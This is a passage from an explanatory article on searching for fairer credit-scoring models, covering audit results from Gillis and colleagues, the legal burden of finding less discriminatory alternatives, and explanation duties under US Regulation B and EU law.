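- **An unfinished search.** The best classifier found can still count as a discovery, while the solver's lower bound limits how much fairer any other could be.

The weights in this program can be fractions. Every scoring table that uses the same features is also a linear classifier, so a refutation applies to those tables too. But it does not rule out a fairer black box or a fairer table with other features. Likewise, proving that no five-row table is fairer does not rule out a fairer table with more rows.

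As printed, the program has only SLIM's one-sided error constraint, so the solver could close the gap by counting correct predictions as errors. The smallest gap it reports can therefore be too small but never too large. If it finds that no model gets below a given gap, that result is still valid, but a model that appears to do so needs checking.

### Do the alternatives hold up?

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits using three data sets, two kinds of existing model (logistic regression and random forests) and three situations (ordinary lending, stricter lending and a market where fewer people repay). They gave the CPLEX solver an hour for each audit and found a fairer alternative every time. In 14 audits, the solver proved that this alternative was the fairest linear classifier within the limits.

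They then tested the alternatives on new people. The table shows the results for logistic regression in ordinary lending, with the existing model first and the alternative second. The groups are men and women, except in the home equity data, where they are people with and without a thin credit file. In the income data, the models predict who has a high income, so "refused" means a predicted low income and "approved" means a predicted high one.

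| Data | Gap in audit sample | Gap among new people | Wrongly refused, new people | Wrongly approved, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 13.9 → 3.3 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 → 0.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The gap was smaller among new people in 15 of the 18 audits, which Gillis and colleagues count as success. But the alternative also has to serve the business need. In their results, only three of the 18 still met both error limits among new people, even with the half-point allowance for random forests. All three used the income data and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

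On a new sample of about 139 good borrowers and 61 defaulters, the German credit alternative approved about 30 more good borrowers but also 17 more defaulters. Gillis and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default. By that rule, the 17 extra defaulters would cancel the profit from 51 good borrowers. The program had fitted 56 features to only about 200 people, so it could easily have overfitted.

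Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that once outcomes are known, someone can almost always find a fairer alternative for those same people, for example by reversing a few mistaken refusals. It is much harder to show that the alternative will work for people whose outcomes are still unknown. They also prove that only certain combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, so some demands are impossible to meet. Gillis and colleagues treat finding such an alternative as a reason to revisit the model, not as a replacement for it. A challenger would have a stronger case with an alternative that passed both tests on held-out people.

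The law also doesn't settle how good an alternative has to be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that courts and regulators have sometimes asked for "equally effective" alternatives and sometimes for "approximately equally effective" ones. Some lenders accept a loss of one or two percentage points in accuracy or another performance measure. In a test on 600 people, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a test that small may not show whether a model stays within such a limit.

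It is also unsettled who has to search for a less discriminatory model. The burden at the third step usually falls on the challenger, who rarely has the lender's data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to make a reasonable search, because a model is hardly necessary if they could have found an equally accurate and fairer one with reasonable effort. Interviews with 35 people in the field for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) suggest that financial institutions already do more testing than companies in most other industries, but in different ways.

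A corrected black box can serve as an alternative only if its correction is lawful. Gillis and colleagues also rule out models that decide by chance, because a rejected applicant could keep applying until accepted.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

The new rule leaves in place the duty to explain a refusal of credit. Regulation B entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons, and "you failed to reach the required score" is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and lenders may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

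The commentary suggests comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed. For example, the borrower in Chi and Birbil's table had 9 points for a late payment and 3 for using 30% of the available credit. If people who just passed averaged 1 and 2 points, the differences would be 8 and 1, so the late payment would be the main reason.

Fairness adjustments can make these notices awkward, because the made-up lender might have to give place of residence as a reason. A lender using a corrected black box must first work out which features produced the score, often with an approximate explanation method. If a group's cut-off or a random draw caused the refusal, an honest notice would have to mention it. No court or regulator appears to have decided how a lender should explain a refusal that depended on chance.

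### The European Union

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Singh and Castillo note that systems that predict reoffending are also high-risk. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

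The Act may not cover every scoring rule. Its definition of an AI system requires a machine that infers how to produce outputs. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some systems based on established methods such as linear and logistic regression. If a solver fits a scoring table and a doctor adds up the points on paper, the table could fall inside or outside the definition. The definition clearly covers a large ensemble of decision trees, with or without a fairness correction.

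For covered systems, Article 10 requires developers to look for biases in their data and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* points out that such rules leave developers to choose among many definitions of fairness. Article 10 also sets no tolerance, so a program that keeps a fairness gap below 5 points is evidence of effort but doesn't prove compliance.

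As enacted in 2024, Article 10 also lets developers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This suits a scoring rule that uses ethnicity only in training, but is less suited to a correction that needs every new applicant's ethnicity. No court appears to have decided whether the permission covers such a correction. Sex and age are not in this especially sensitive category, but ordinary data protection and discrimination law still apply.

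Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither requires a model whose scores people can calculate by hand, so a well-documented black box may comply.

EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an Austrian credit assessment case that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and showing how different data would have changed the result may be sufficient. Anyone can work out such a change from a short scoring table by changing one row. For a corrected black box,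 the company has to rerun the model with different data and also explain the correction.
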